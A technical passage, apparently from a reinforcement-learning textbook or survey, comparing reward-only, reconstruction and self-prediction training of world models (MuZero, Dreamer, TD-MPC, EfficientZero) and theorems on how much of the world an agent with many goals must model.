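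## Reward-only training compared with reconstruction and self-prediction

MuZero's decoded images often lack the moving objects that its plans depend on. An engineer who wants a model to represent such objects reliably can add a training target besides reward, value and policy. The two usual choices are the observation and the model's own next latent state.

### Three training signals

The best-known agents that learn by reconstruction are the Dreamer series, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. Dreamer encodes images into a latent state, learns to predict how that state changes, and trains its policy and value function on imagined sequences of latent states. It doesn't use tree search. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, write out the loss of the third version, DreamerV3. For one step it is

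$$-\log p(o_t|s_t) - \log p(r_t|s_t) - \log p(c_t|s_t) + \max\big(1, \text{KL}[\text{sg}(q_t)\,\|\,p_t]\big) + 0.1\max\big(1, \text{KL}[q_t\,\|\,\text{sg}(p_t)]\big)$$

The first term measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the image $o_t$ from the latent state $s_t$. The next two do the same for the reward and for $c_t$, which records whether the episode continues. In the last two terms, $p_t$ is the model's prediction of part of the latent state without using the image, and $q_t$ is the encoding of that part computed using the image. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The fourth term therefore trains the prediction to match the encoding, and the fifth trains the encoding to be easier to predict.

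In the robot and charger example, the latent state has to record the colour of the light. Since that colour is a coin toss, even a perfect model has a divergence of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ at every step. This is below the threshold of 1, so it adds nothing to the loss that training could reduce. With ten independent lights, the divergence is 6.9, and more training can't reduce it as long as the encoder records all ten colours.

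The simplest self-prediction loss, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives for an agent called TD-MPC, is

$$\lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - \text{sg}(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the next latent state that the model predicts and $s_{t+1}$ is the encoding of the real next observation. TD-MPC adds squared errors for reward and value and has no decoder. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, tested an improved version on 104 continuous-control tasks with a single set of hyperparameters, and it did better overall than the earlier agents they compared it with. EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, built on MuZero, keeps MuZero's three targets. It adds a self-prediction loss over five imagined steps, which compares the directions of the two vectors instead of the distance between them.

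MuZero trains only on reward, value and policy targets. The table compares the reward, reconstruction and self-prediction signals as if agents used each one alone, although in practice they combine them.

| | Reconstruction | Self-prediction | Reward, value and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for each step | 12,288 numbers for a 64 × 64 colour image | hundreds or thousands of numbers | about 20 numbers in Atari |
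| What a perfect fit must encode | everything visible | whatever the latent state needs to predict itself | whatever changes the targets |
| What it may drop | nothing visible | anything, even the whole observation | anything that doesn't change the targets |
| Typical failure | spends capacity on large, irrelevant areas | collapses, or tracks predictable distractors | learns too little when rewards are rare or values are inaccurate |

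The counts exaggerate the differences because neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, but a reward that is nearly always 0 still gives the model almost nothing to learn from.

### What each signal keeps

Ni and colleagues prove that the resulting representations are nested. If a latent state is enough to predict the reward and the next observation, it is also enough to predict the reward and the next latent state, because the encoder computes the next latent state from the current one, the action and the next observation. A latent state that is enough to predict the reward and the next latent state also preserves the optimal action values, as any bisimulation does. Neither implication holds in reverse. With perfect training, reconstruction therefore keeps the most information and value prediction the least.

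This order may not hold when a model has limited capacity. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, built artificial observations of 102 numbers. Two were a signal that moved by the amount of a random action, and the other 100 were noise, redrawn at every step. They trained encoders with 100 latent numbers in three ways, then tested what the latent states contained.

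All 102 numbers varied by about the same amount, so the reconstruction loss did not favor the signal over the noise. Even when the latent state was almost as large as the observation, the signal was much harder to read from it than from the raw numbers. The second encoder was trained with a contrastive loss, which teaches a model to pick out the real next latent state from a set of alternatives. This encoder reduced the errors in reading the signal and in predicting the next latent state about a hundredfold, but lost almost everything else. An encoder trained on both losses reconstructed the observation nearly as well as the first, and its next latent state was almost 50 times easier to predict.

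The experiment had no reward. The contrastive loss kept the two numbers because they were predictable, and it would have kept them just as well if they had described something irrelevant to the task, such as the positions of a clock's hands.

Reconstruction can lose relevant parts of an image as well as keep irrelevant ones. A ball that covers 4 pixels of a 64 × 64 image makes up 0.1% of it, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. Morihira and colleagues tested this by shrinking the important objects in standard control tasks, for example reducing a target to a third of its size. Their agent, R2-Dreamer, replaces DreamerV3's reconstruction term with a loss that matches the latent state to an encoding of the image. It performed about as well as DreamerV3 on the standard tasks and substantially better on the ones with tiny objects.

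### Collapse, and how agents avoid it

Self-prediction has a trivial solution. If the encoder maps every observation to the same vector, the model can predict the next latent state perfectly and the loss is zero. In the robot's world, reward prediction rules this out, because the model can't use the same latent state to predict a reward of 1 near the charger and 0 away from it. But if the robot has never found its charger, every reward it has seen is 0, and the model can predict that from a single vector too.

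The stop-gradient helps. Without it, training can lower the loss by changing the target as well as the prediction, and a constant target is the easiest to predict. Ni and colleagues prove that with it, a simple linear model doesn't collapse. Suppose the latent state is $z = \phi^\top h$, where $h$ is the recent history. The model predicts the next latent state as $\theta^\top z$ plus a term for the action, and $e$ is the prediction error. If the predictor $\theta$ is always at its best for the current encoder, then

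$$\mathbb{E}[z e^\top] = 0.$$

Gradient descent changes the encoder in proportion to $-\mathbb{E}[h e^\top]\theta^\top$. Multiplying this by $\phi^\top$ gives $-\mathbb{E}[z e^\top]\theta^\top$, which is zero, so $\phi^\top\phi$ never changes during training. An encoder that starts with 50 independent features still has 50 at the end.

The proof assumes a linear encoder, but experiments with nonlinear encoders roughly agree with it. Ni and colleagues measured how many of 50 latent dimensions the encoder used on simulated walking and running robots. Without a stop-gradient, the number fell sharply and so did the agents' scores, while with one the number fell less. On a set of grid puzzles, the number stayed high only when the target came from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

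The stop-gradient protects useless features as well as useful ones. If a robot's encoder records the colour of the random light, its target becomes harder to predict. Without the stop-gradient, training would therefore push the encoder to drop the colour. With the stop-gradient, the self-prediction loss has no effect on how the encoder treats the colour once the predictor has learned to ignore it.

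Many agents also use data augmentation, usually by shifting the image a few pixels at random. Morihira and colleagues consider this a weakness, since a shift can push a small object out of view, and changing colours does harm when colour matters. They also argue that agents without decoders depend on augmentation to avoid collapse. That seems too strong as a general claim, because *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) added self-prediction to MuZero without image-specific augmentation, and it worked well.

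### When modelling irrelevant detail costs performance

*Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) trained Dreamer and two versions without a decoder on three control tasks, with three runs each. With the usual plain background, all three agents ended at about the same level. When full-colour natural videos played in the background, Dreamer made little progress on any task, while a version with a contrastive loss did much better.

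Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, give the most informative comparison, because they changed the loss while keeping the architecture. Their agent, VIBES, maximises

$$\log \frac{p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{p_{\text{adv}}(s_t \mid \text{full history})} + \log p(r_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The numerator is the model's prediction of the next latent state from the current one. The denominator comes from a second network, the adversary, which predicts the same latent state from all past observations and actions. If the adversary predicts better, the encoder must have discarded information that helps predict later latent states, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. Freed and colleagues prove that, if perfect predictions are possible and the data cover every history and action, every optimum of this objective groups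 histories by a bisimulation.

That doesn't guarantee that the model ignores distractors, since a representation that keeps the whole history is also a bisimulation. A separate restriction pushes the model to discard information. Its latent state is a fixed-length vector with a little random noise, so it can hold only a limited amount.

They tested VIBES on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, in which videos play in the background, the agent's body changes colour and the camera moves. The scores are average returns over five runs of 500,000 steps, measured with videos the agents had not seen in training.

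| Agent | Mean of six tasks | Reaching a target | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 556 |
| Same architecture with reconstruction | 417 | 360 | 639 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 547 |

VIBES had the highest mean score of the eleven methods in the comparison. Replacing its objective with reconstruction lowered its mean score by 284 points, but reconstruction did slightly better on walking and almost as well on running. Freed and colleagues don't know why. The gap between the last two rows shows that the loss isn't the only reason DreamerV3 did badly.

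In two robot-arm tasks, the background was a photograph-like indoor scene that stayed fixed throughout each episode. DreamerV3 scored 607 for lifting a cube and 851 for turning a tap, and VIBES scored 562 and 757, which is not a statistically significant difference. DreamerV3 did model the scenery. When Freed and colleagues looked up the latent states closest to a given one, about 41% came from the same scene with DreamerV3, compared with 6% to 8% with VIBES and about 1% by chance. But DreamerV3 had 10.5 million parameters, about three times as many as VIBES, which was enough to model the scenery and still do the tasks well. A version of DreamerV3 with 0.7 million parameters scored only 435 and 105. Shrinking a network affects more than its ability to model scenery, so this isn't a clean test, but it fits the view that irrelevant detail hurts performance when it takes up capacity the task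 needs.

A fixed scene is also easy to predict. A video, or a background that changes at random, gives the model new detail to predict at every step. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) draws a new background image at random for each step. Its agent learns where to look and reconstructs only those regions. With distractors, it averaged 490 against DreamerV3's 397, but without them it averaged 708 against 777. In the running version of the walker task, it scored 245 points more than DreamerV3 with distractors and 250 fewer on a clean background. Filtering hurts performance when there is little to filter, because the filter sometimes hides something useful.

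We know less about large models. Dreamer 4, the latest of the series, first trains an image encoder by reconstruction, then freezes it, so reward has no influence on what the encoder keeps. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) reorganised the latent state of a 350-million-parameter model of this type to separate the parts that predict reward from the rest. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, planning improved from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six tasks with a changed background, object or maze. These are small gains from 20 episodes per task.

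### Which losses filter out distractors

Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 random numbers, as distractors, to the observations of simulated robots. All the agents used the same algorithm and differed only in the extra loss, and none of them planned, so the differences in performance came from the representation. As the distractors increased, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that used self-prediction. The agent that learned only from value did worse than both. In theory, training only on reward should have been the safest choice, because the distractors never change the reward and the agent never has to predict them.

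A network may still not learn which inputs to ignore, even if its loss doesn't require it to model the distractors. Finding 17 useful numbers among 273 from value errors alone is a hard statistical problem, especially while the value targets are inaccurate.

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, with 370 combinations of task and noise. It compares five methods that train distances between latent states to match a bisimulation metric or a similar measure, and also tests two simpler agents. SAC learns only from the usual value and policy losses, and DeepMDP adds reward prediction and self-prediction to SAC. The table gives average returns over six noisy control tasks, with and without layer normalisation, a standard rescaling of the latent state.

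| Agent | Losses that train the encoder | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | value | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | value, reward, self-prediction | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | value, reward, self-prediction, metric | 226 | 312 |
| SimSR | value, self-prediction, metric | 776 | 772 |

Self-prediction improved performance greatly, but only when combined with normalisation. Without normalisation, DeepMDP did worse on average than plain SAC. SimSR has its own form of normalisation, so it doesn't need the extra step. This dependence on normalisation may explain some of the contradictory results in earlier work, where researchers often changed the loss and the architecture together.

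Luo and colleagues also measured directly how well each encoder ignored noise. They took the average distance $P$ between the latent states of two observations that differ only in noise, and the average distance $N$ between those of two observations drawn at random, and computed

$$\frac{N - P}{N + P}.$$

An encoder that ignores noise completely scores 1. If near-red and near-blue were 0.1 apart in the robot's latent space, and random pairs were 0.9 apart on average, the score would be 0.8. To isolate the effect of the metric loss, which trains an encoder to approximate a bisimulation metric, Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder that had no influence on the agent's behaviour. The metric loss alone removed some noise, but the simpler self-prediction loss alone removed more, and adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally did not help further.

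In the same study, greyscale background videos, which many earlier papers used as distractors, were hardly more difficult than a clean background, even for SAC. Success with them is weak evidence that a method can ignore irrelevant detail. The hardest setting was independent random noise in every background pixel.

Self-prediction favours features that are predictable, even when they are irrelevant to the task, and tests with random noise don't expose this weakness. In Li's experiments, an agent that predicted encodings of future images did well on plain backgrounds but failed on all three tasks when coloured balls bounced around behind the robot. Li suggests that the agent could achieve a low loss by encoding the balls' motion. Unlike random noise, that motion is predictable, which would reconcile this failure with the good results of Ni and colleagues. The test was small, though, and a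 version of the agent with better normalisation might not have failed.

### When dropping reconstruction costs performance

Reconstruction is most useful when rewards are rare. Ni and colleagues compared the same three kinds of training on 20 grid puzzles in which the agent sees only part of the grid and receives a reward only when it finishes. Predicting observations worked best, followed by self-prediction and then learning from value alone. The observations were small and contained no distractors, so almost everything the agent had to predict was useful. Ni and colleagues recommend self-prediction for tasks with distractors and observation prediction for tasks with sparse rewards, which leaves no clear advice for tasks with both.

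Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, is a harder test of the same kind. The agent has to explore, gather materials and make tools, and its score depends mainly on how many different achievements it unlocks. Agents without reconstruction had done badly on it. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) removed the decoder from DreamerV3 and trained the model to predict an encoding of the next image instead.

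| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| DreamerV3, with reconstruction | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP, without reward training its latent states | 12.7% |
| MuDreamer, which predicts values and actions | 7.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP, without the two KL terms | 6.3% |
| Neither reconstruction nor prediction of the next encoding | 3.2% |

The difference between the top two rows could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$), and DreamerV3 collected more total reward, 11.7 against 9.8. Hauri and Zenke also cite a score of 19.4% for a Dreamer that chooses more carefully which memories to learn from, so the best result in their comparison still came from an agent with a decoder. But the agent in the bottom row scored less than a quarter as much as DreamerV3, even though its model still predicted rewards and kept Dreamer's KL terms, which are themselves a form of self-prediction. Hauri and Zenke suspect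 that the KL terms are too weak on their own because their targets are random and discrete.

Removing reward from the training of the latent states lowered the agent's Crafter score by 3.5 points, while removing the prediction of the next encoding lowered it by 13. Most of the information the agent needed about Crafter therefore came from predicting what it would see. Reward still trained the agent's behaviour in both cases, so these results don't show that the agent could do without it.

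MuDreamer is the closest of these agents to MuZero, because it learns its model by predicting values, rewards and the actions the agent took. In other tests, it matched Dreamer on Atari games and standard control tasks, and beat it when the backgrounds were natural scenes. Its low score on Crafter is therefore due to the task as much as the method. Hauri and Zenke attribute the score to how little information actions give in Crafter.

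How much dropping reconstruction hurts performance depends largely on what replaces it. A model seems to need some dense target when rewards are rare, but the target doesn't have to be the image. Removing the decoder also saves computation. R2-Dreamer trained 1.59 times as fast as DreamerV3.

### Why MuZero's descendants add self-prediction

Ye and colleagues found that MuZero performed poorly when it had only two hours of play from each Atari game. They argue that the reward, value and policy targets provide too little training signal, because rewards are often zero and the value and policy targets depend on the agent's own estimates, which are still being learned. The encoding of the next observation, by contrast, gives the dynamics function hundreds of numbers to match at every step.

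Self-prediction also reduces the mismatch that de Vries and colleagues found between predicted and encoded latent states, so what the network learns about real observations is more likely to apply inside the search tree.

With two hours of play per game, EfficientZero reached a mean score of 194% of human level and a median of 109%, the first superhuman result on Atari from so little experience. MuZero's published scores were much higher, but it had used about 50,000 times as many frames. EfficientZero also made two other changes to MuZero, so its results can't be attributed to self-prediction alone, though Ye and colleagues report that self-prediction was critical in most games. De Vries and colleagues tested a similar loss in two simple environments, where the agent received a few exact numbers instead of images, and found mixed effects.

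Anand and colleagues' experiments suggest that self-prediction does more than help agents reach the same abstraction with less data. If that were its only benefit, reward could still be the right guide to abstraction. They trained agents on 500 levels of each of 16 games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, and tested them on levels the agents had never seen. The maximum score is 1.

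| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a five-step model but no planning | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

In the second row, learning to predict reward and value five steps ahead, without planning, closed about two thirds of the gap between Q-learning and MuZero. This result is relevant to Jinke He and colleagues' suggestion that MuZero's model matters mainly because it improves the network's representation.

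All three extra losses helped, and reconstruction helped least. With the contrastive loss, MuZero matched its original score using a third of the data. Among agents with equal scores on the training levels, those with an extra loss generally did better on new levels, so the benefit wasn't only speed. The extra losses also made little difference with 10 training levels and a large difference with 100 or more, whereas one might expect the opposite if they only made up for a shortage of experience.

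To see what the original MuZero had left out, Anand and colleagues trained a decoder on its latent states without letting the decoder affect them. This avoids the main problem with Guei and colleagues' pictures, where the decoder also trained the model. In the game *Chaser*, MuZero's current latent state contained the exact position of the player's character, but its prediction five steps ahead did not. When MuZero was also trained with reconstruction, the prediction still contained the position. The character's position clearly matters for the score, so training on reward, value and policy alone had failed to preserve a relevant detail.

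This result is consistent with the theory of value equivalence, which describes which models are good enough but doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn one. EfficientZero, UniZero and similar systems suggest that training on reward alone often can't produce a good abstraction, even where reward would be enough to tell whether an abstraction is good. The remedy also changes the target of learning, since it pushes the model towards bisimulation, the strictest of the five criteria for merging states, and lets the model keep anything it can predict, whether or not the reward depends on it.

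Reconstruction made little difference to how well MuZero adapted to new tasks in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero with and without reconstruction on 10 or 45 tasks, then switched to new ones with different reward functions. Before any further training, the success rates with 10 training tasks were 26.5% for MuZero alone and 25.0% with reconstruction. With 45 training tasks, they were 17.7% and 18.5%. After further training on the new tasks, the agents with reconstruction ended slightly ahead, at 97.5% against 94.1% with 10 training tasks and 81.7% against 76.7% with 45, but they had not learned any faster.

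## When the reward changes: one task, many tasks and the full world model

The robot could ignore the light because its only reward came from being near the charger. Suppose its owner now changes the reward. Switching place gives a reward of 1 if the light is red and −1 if it is blue, and staying put gives 0. The room, the light and the two actions are unchanged.

A robot that sees the light should switch on red and stay on blue. It then earns 0.5 per step on average, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its average value is 0.5/0.1 = 5. A robot whose latent state records only its position has to treat red and blue alike. Each time it switches, it is as likely to lose 1 as to gain 1, so every policy it can follow has a value of 0.

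| What the robot keeps | Best average value, charger reward | Best average value, new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Position and light | 9.5 | 5 |
| Position only | 9.5 | 0 |
| Light only | 5 | 5 |

Each reward has a perfect two-state abstraction, but the two abstractions differ, and a robot that might face either task needs all four states. To learn the other task, the robot whose encoder discarded the light's colour would have to retrain the encoder as well as the policy and value networks, because those networks no longer receive the colour.

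The damage is sometimes less severe. In Anand and colleagues' robot-arm tests, adding reconstruction made little difference to how well MuZero adapted to new rewards. One possible reason is that the agents had already trained on at least 10 tasks, which may have covered most of what the new ones required.

### How many rewards determine the whole model

Fix a policy, and let $P$ be the table of transition probabilities under it, with a row for each state and a column for each next state. Let $r$ be a reward that depends only on the state. The policy's values satisfy $v = r + \gamma P v$. Now take a model with the same reward but its own transition table $\tilde P$, and suppose it gives the policy the same values, so that $v = r + \gamma \tilde P v$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

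$$(\tilde P - P)\,v = 0.$$

With a single reward, many wrong tables satisfy this. Suppose instead that the model gives the right values for $|S|$ different rewards, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Put the rewards side by side as the columns of a square matrix $R$, and the values as the columns of $V$. Then

$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} R \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\tilde P - P)\,V = 0.$$

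$R$ is invertible because its columns are linearly independent, so $V$ is invertible too. Multiplying the second equation by $V^{-1}$ gives $\tilde P = P$, so the model must have the policy's true transitions.

A reward of 1 in every state has the value $1/(1-\gamma)$ in any model, because probabilities add up to 1, so it cannot distinguish between models. The robot's four states therefore need only three informative rewards, for example 1 for being near the charger, 1 for a red light, and 1 for both at once. If the robot always stays put, the value of the red-light reward is 5.5 when the light is red and 4.5 when it is blue. The model in which the light always turns red gives 10 and 9, so it is no longer acceptable.

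The proof requires the model to use the true rewards. A model in which nothing ever changes could still match the values 5.5 and 4.5 if its reward were 0.55 per step under a red light and 0.45 under a blue one. The proof also covers only the actions that the policy takes. The same argument works for each action separately if the model gives the right optimal action values and the optimal value functions for the different rewards are linearly independent. This independence holds for the robot's three rewards and the constant one. Each of the robot's three rewards then gives one equation for each of the eight combinations of state and action, which is exactly enough to determine the 24 free transition numbers.

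Adding functions or policies to the sets used in value equivalence also eventually ruled out every model except the true one. Here the extra constraints come from new tasks, which is how a real agent would most likely encounter them.

### Limited families of rewards

Most agents will face more than one reward but far fewer than one for every state of the world. An engineer can describe such a family by choosing $d$ features of states and actions, $f_1, \dots, f_d$, and assuming that every reward is a weighted sum of them:

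$$r(s,a) = w_1 f_1(s,a) + \dots + w_d f_d(s,a)$$

A policy's successor features are the expected discounted sums of each feature when the agent follows that policy. Their sum weighted by $w_1, \dots, w_d$ is the policy's value for the reward with those weights, so an agent that has learned the successor features can evaluate the policy for any reward in the family without further learning.

For the robot, let the first feature be 1 when it begins a step near the charger, and let the second be 1 for switching on red, −1 for switching on blue and 0 for staying. The original reward has weights (1, 0) and the new one has weights (0, 1). Suppose the robot has learned the successor features of only two policies, "always stay" and "always switch". Under the new reward, both have an average value of 0. But switching once and then following either policy is worth 1 if the light is red and −1 if it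 is blue, while staying is worth 0 in both cases. The robot therefore gets the optimal policy immediately by choosing the best action in each state.

This works only because someone included the second feature before the task changed. The features therefore set the level of abstraction. If they include an indicator for every state, the successor features determine the policy's whole transition table. With fewer features, the model only has to predict their expected discounted totals correctly.

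Such a model can also be wrong about how the features occur together. Suppose the robot's moves fail one time in ten, and its two features are being near the charger and seeing a red light. A model in which the light is always red after a failed move, and red four times in nine after a successful one, predicts the correct probability for each feature separately. When the robot tries to be near the charger, the model gives a 90% chance of being there and a 50% chance of a red light, as in the real world. But it gives a 40% chance of both, when the true chance is 45%. No reward in the family depends on the combination, so the mistake doesn't affect any value.

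Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested how many independent prediction targets a network needs to represent several quantities in its input. The images contained four slowly changing quantities and a much more conspicuous distractor. Vakalis trained a Dreamer-style model to reconstruct the images and predict between one and four independent combinations of the quantities, then examined its latent state with linear probes. Each combination added one recoverable quantity, up to four. The probes explained only 10% of the variation in the four quantities when the model was trained on a single value target, compared with 77% when it was trained on the full set. The number of recoverable quantities was the same when the predictions went through the model's value head, though the probes recovered each one less accurately.

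This one-for-one pattern arises partly because each target was a simple weighted sum. A model can learn more than one quantity from a single reward if the reward depends on them in a more complicated way or if the model predicts it over several steps. In the linear quadratic Gaussian example, a single cost was enough to recover both the cart's position and its velocity. A single reward was also enough in Vakalis's tests when reconstruction already captured the relevant quantities, but when it didn't, giving one target more weight could not make up for the missing targets.

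### What one optimal policy reveals

So far the argument has been about values. We can also ask how much of the world an agent must have captured in order to act well, whatever is inside it. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, answer this for a single reward. They imagine an observer who at first considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely, and who then learns which policy is optimal. If the reward depends on the state and isn't constant, the observer gains exactly

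$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

of information about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions.

The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is best. Each of the $m^n$ deterministic policies is therefore equally likely to be optimal. Almost every environment has only one optimal policy. With four states and two actions, there are 16 policies, so learning which one is optimal gives the observer 4 bits. Recording the 24 transition numbers to the nearest hundredth would take well over 100 bits. Acting optimally for one reward therefore requires very little of the information in a full model.

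### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at a very large range of goals, anyone who can query its choices can work out the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error.

The paper assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the exact state, and its policy is deterministic. It receives a goal instead of a reward function, and its actions can depend on that goal and on everything that has happened so far.

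The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these sub-goals in order, and its depth is how many it has. "Eventually reach the charger, then see a red light at the next step" has depth 2. A composite goal lets the agent succeed by completing any one of several sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or find an engineer.

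An agent counts as competent, with failure rate $\delta$ and maximum depth $n$, if for every goal up to that depth

$$\Pr(\text{agent succeeds}) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\Pr(\text{best possible agent succeeds}).$$

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The condition concerns only performance, so it applies to any architecture and training method.

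Let $p$ be the true probability of moving from one given state to another after a given action. The theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ with

$$|\hat p - p| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $p = 0.5$, goals of depth 51 and an agent with $\delta = 0$, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would require goals of depth 5,001. The bound is larger relative to the probability when events are rare. For $p = 0.01$ and depth 51, it is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a perfectly competent agent might treat the event as impossible.

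### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof includes a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose we want to know how likely the light is to turn red when the robot stays near the charger under a blue light. The true probability is 0.5. We offer the robot a composite goal with two options:

- First stay put. After that, stay near the charger under a blue light on 25 occasions, with the light turning red at most $k$ times.
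- First switch place. After that, do the same thing on 25 occasions, with the light turning red more than $k$ times.

The first action commits the robot to one option, so it shows which option the robot is pursuing. Each of the 25 tries has two sub-goals, one for getting into position and acting and one for the result. The first action and these 50 sub-goals give a depth of 51.

We then raise $k$ from 0 until the robot first prefers "at most $k$". The chance of 11 or fewer red lights in 25 tries is 34.5%, so at $k = 11$ a perfectly competent robot still bets on more than 11. At $k = 12$ the two options are equally likely, so it may choose either, and at $k = 13$ it must choose "at most 13". Its preference changes at 12 or 13. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, much closer to the truth than the theorem guarantees. A robot with $\delta = 0.5$ could change its preference anywhere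 from 11 to 14, which gives an estimate between 0.44 and 0.56.

To be competent at all these goals, the robot therefore has to account for the light being a coin toss, even though the light never affected the charger reward. The light is relevant because the goals refer to it. If every goal referred only to the robot's position, the same theorem would apply to the two-state version of its world, and the robot could ignore the light. "Full world model" here means a full model of the states the goals can distinguish, and someone has to choose those states before the theorem applies.

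Richens and colleagues also show that competence at immediate goals does not require a full world model. An agent that is optimal for every goal it can reach in a single step, but may fail at anything longer, needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. Its policy would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and there the probability of a given transition could be anything from 0 to 1. The policy can therefore show that one action is at least as likely to succeed as another, but it sets no limits on the probability of any particular transition.

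They tested a simpler version of the procedure in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned a model from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and used it to plan. They gave the procedure only the agents' choices. The table gives the error in the recovered probabilities, averaged over ten agents for each amount of experience.

| Goal depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 10,000 steps of experience |
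|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The errors barely fell beyond depth 50, probably because the remaining error came from what the agents themselves didn't know about the environment. But these agents already had explicit models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, not whether an agent trained without one would acquire one.

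### Random policies and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The first extension allows the agent to choose its actions at random. For $n$ tries, which correspond to a depth of $2n+1$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

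In the example with 25 tries and no failures, this gives 0.18 instead of 0.1. The failure rate also has to be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always do at least half as well as the best agent, but we could learn nothing from its choices.

In the second extension, the agent sees only part of the state. The result holds even if the agent sees nothing. The goals have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can wander at random and will eventually make all 25 tries. Only the first action requires knowledge, because it commits the agent to the more likely option.

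Cifuentes points out that the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know any of the transition probabilities. The extension therefore doesn't show that an agent must model hidden causes that none of its goals refer to.

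A third result reduces the number of goals. The original composite goals can include a huge number of alternative sequences, one for every order in which the red lights might come. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as "one success" or "four failures in a row". If an optimal agent prefers one success to four failures in a row, but prefers three failures in a row to one success, then $p \geq (1-p)^4$ and $p \leq (1-p)^3$. These two preferences alone put $p$ between about 0.28 and 0.32. For a deterministic agent with $\delta$ below 0.5, the error shrinks roughly as $\log n / n$, faster than in the original general bound.

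### Do real agents face such varied goals?

Harwood and colleagues prefer ordinary reward maximisation because they consider this class of goals unnatural. For example, people are unlikely to ask a robot to sit by its charger until a light has turned red at most 12 times in 25. Richens and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that the proof needs only a small number of these goals for each transition, and that other sets of simple tasks would probably work too. The second point seems plausible, since the matrix proof above reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary rewards. But each argument still requires enough tasks to distinguish every state.

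*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger objection to the assumption of uniform competence. It proves that if a deterministic policy depends only on the goal and the current state and isn't optimal, its failure rate will exceed any bound below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to complete each step has only 37% of the best agent's chance of completing 100 steps in a row. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still applies up to a fixed depth, but an imperfect agent can't obtain an arbitrarily accurate model just by being given deeper goals.

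Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. They test an agent on goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition, and an accurate estimate of its probability is guaranteed only if the agent passes. The test needs a reliable value for the true probability, so it suits audits in a simulator better than exploration of an unknown world. In a maze with 625 states, they gave an agent an incomplete model learned from experience. The agent found nearly optimal routes between a key and a door at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the objects, a pen and some paper, were at transitions that had failed the test. An agent can therefore carry out long plans with a model that is accurate only along the routes it uses.

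Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, give a result between these extremes. They consider a robot arm that carries out instructions across a distribution of related tasks. Some skills, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, are useful in every task, while others, such as stacking one block on another, are useful only in some. They prove that an agent that reliably achieves the general skills must have a predictive model of the situations in which those skills apply, but not necessarily of the whole environment. In their tabletop experiments, searching with a partial model earned more reward than searching with a full one, because the search had fewer actions to consider.

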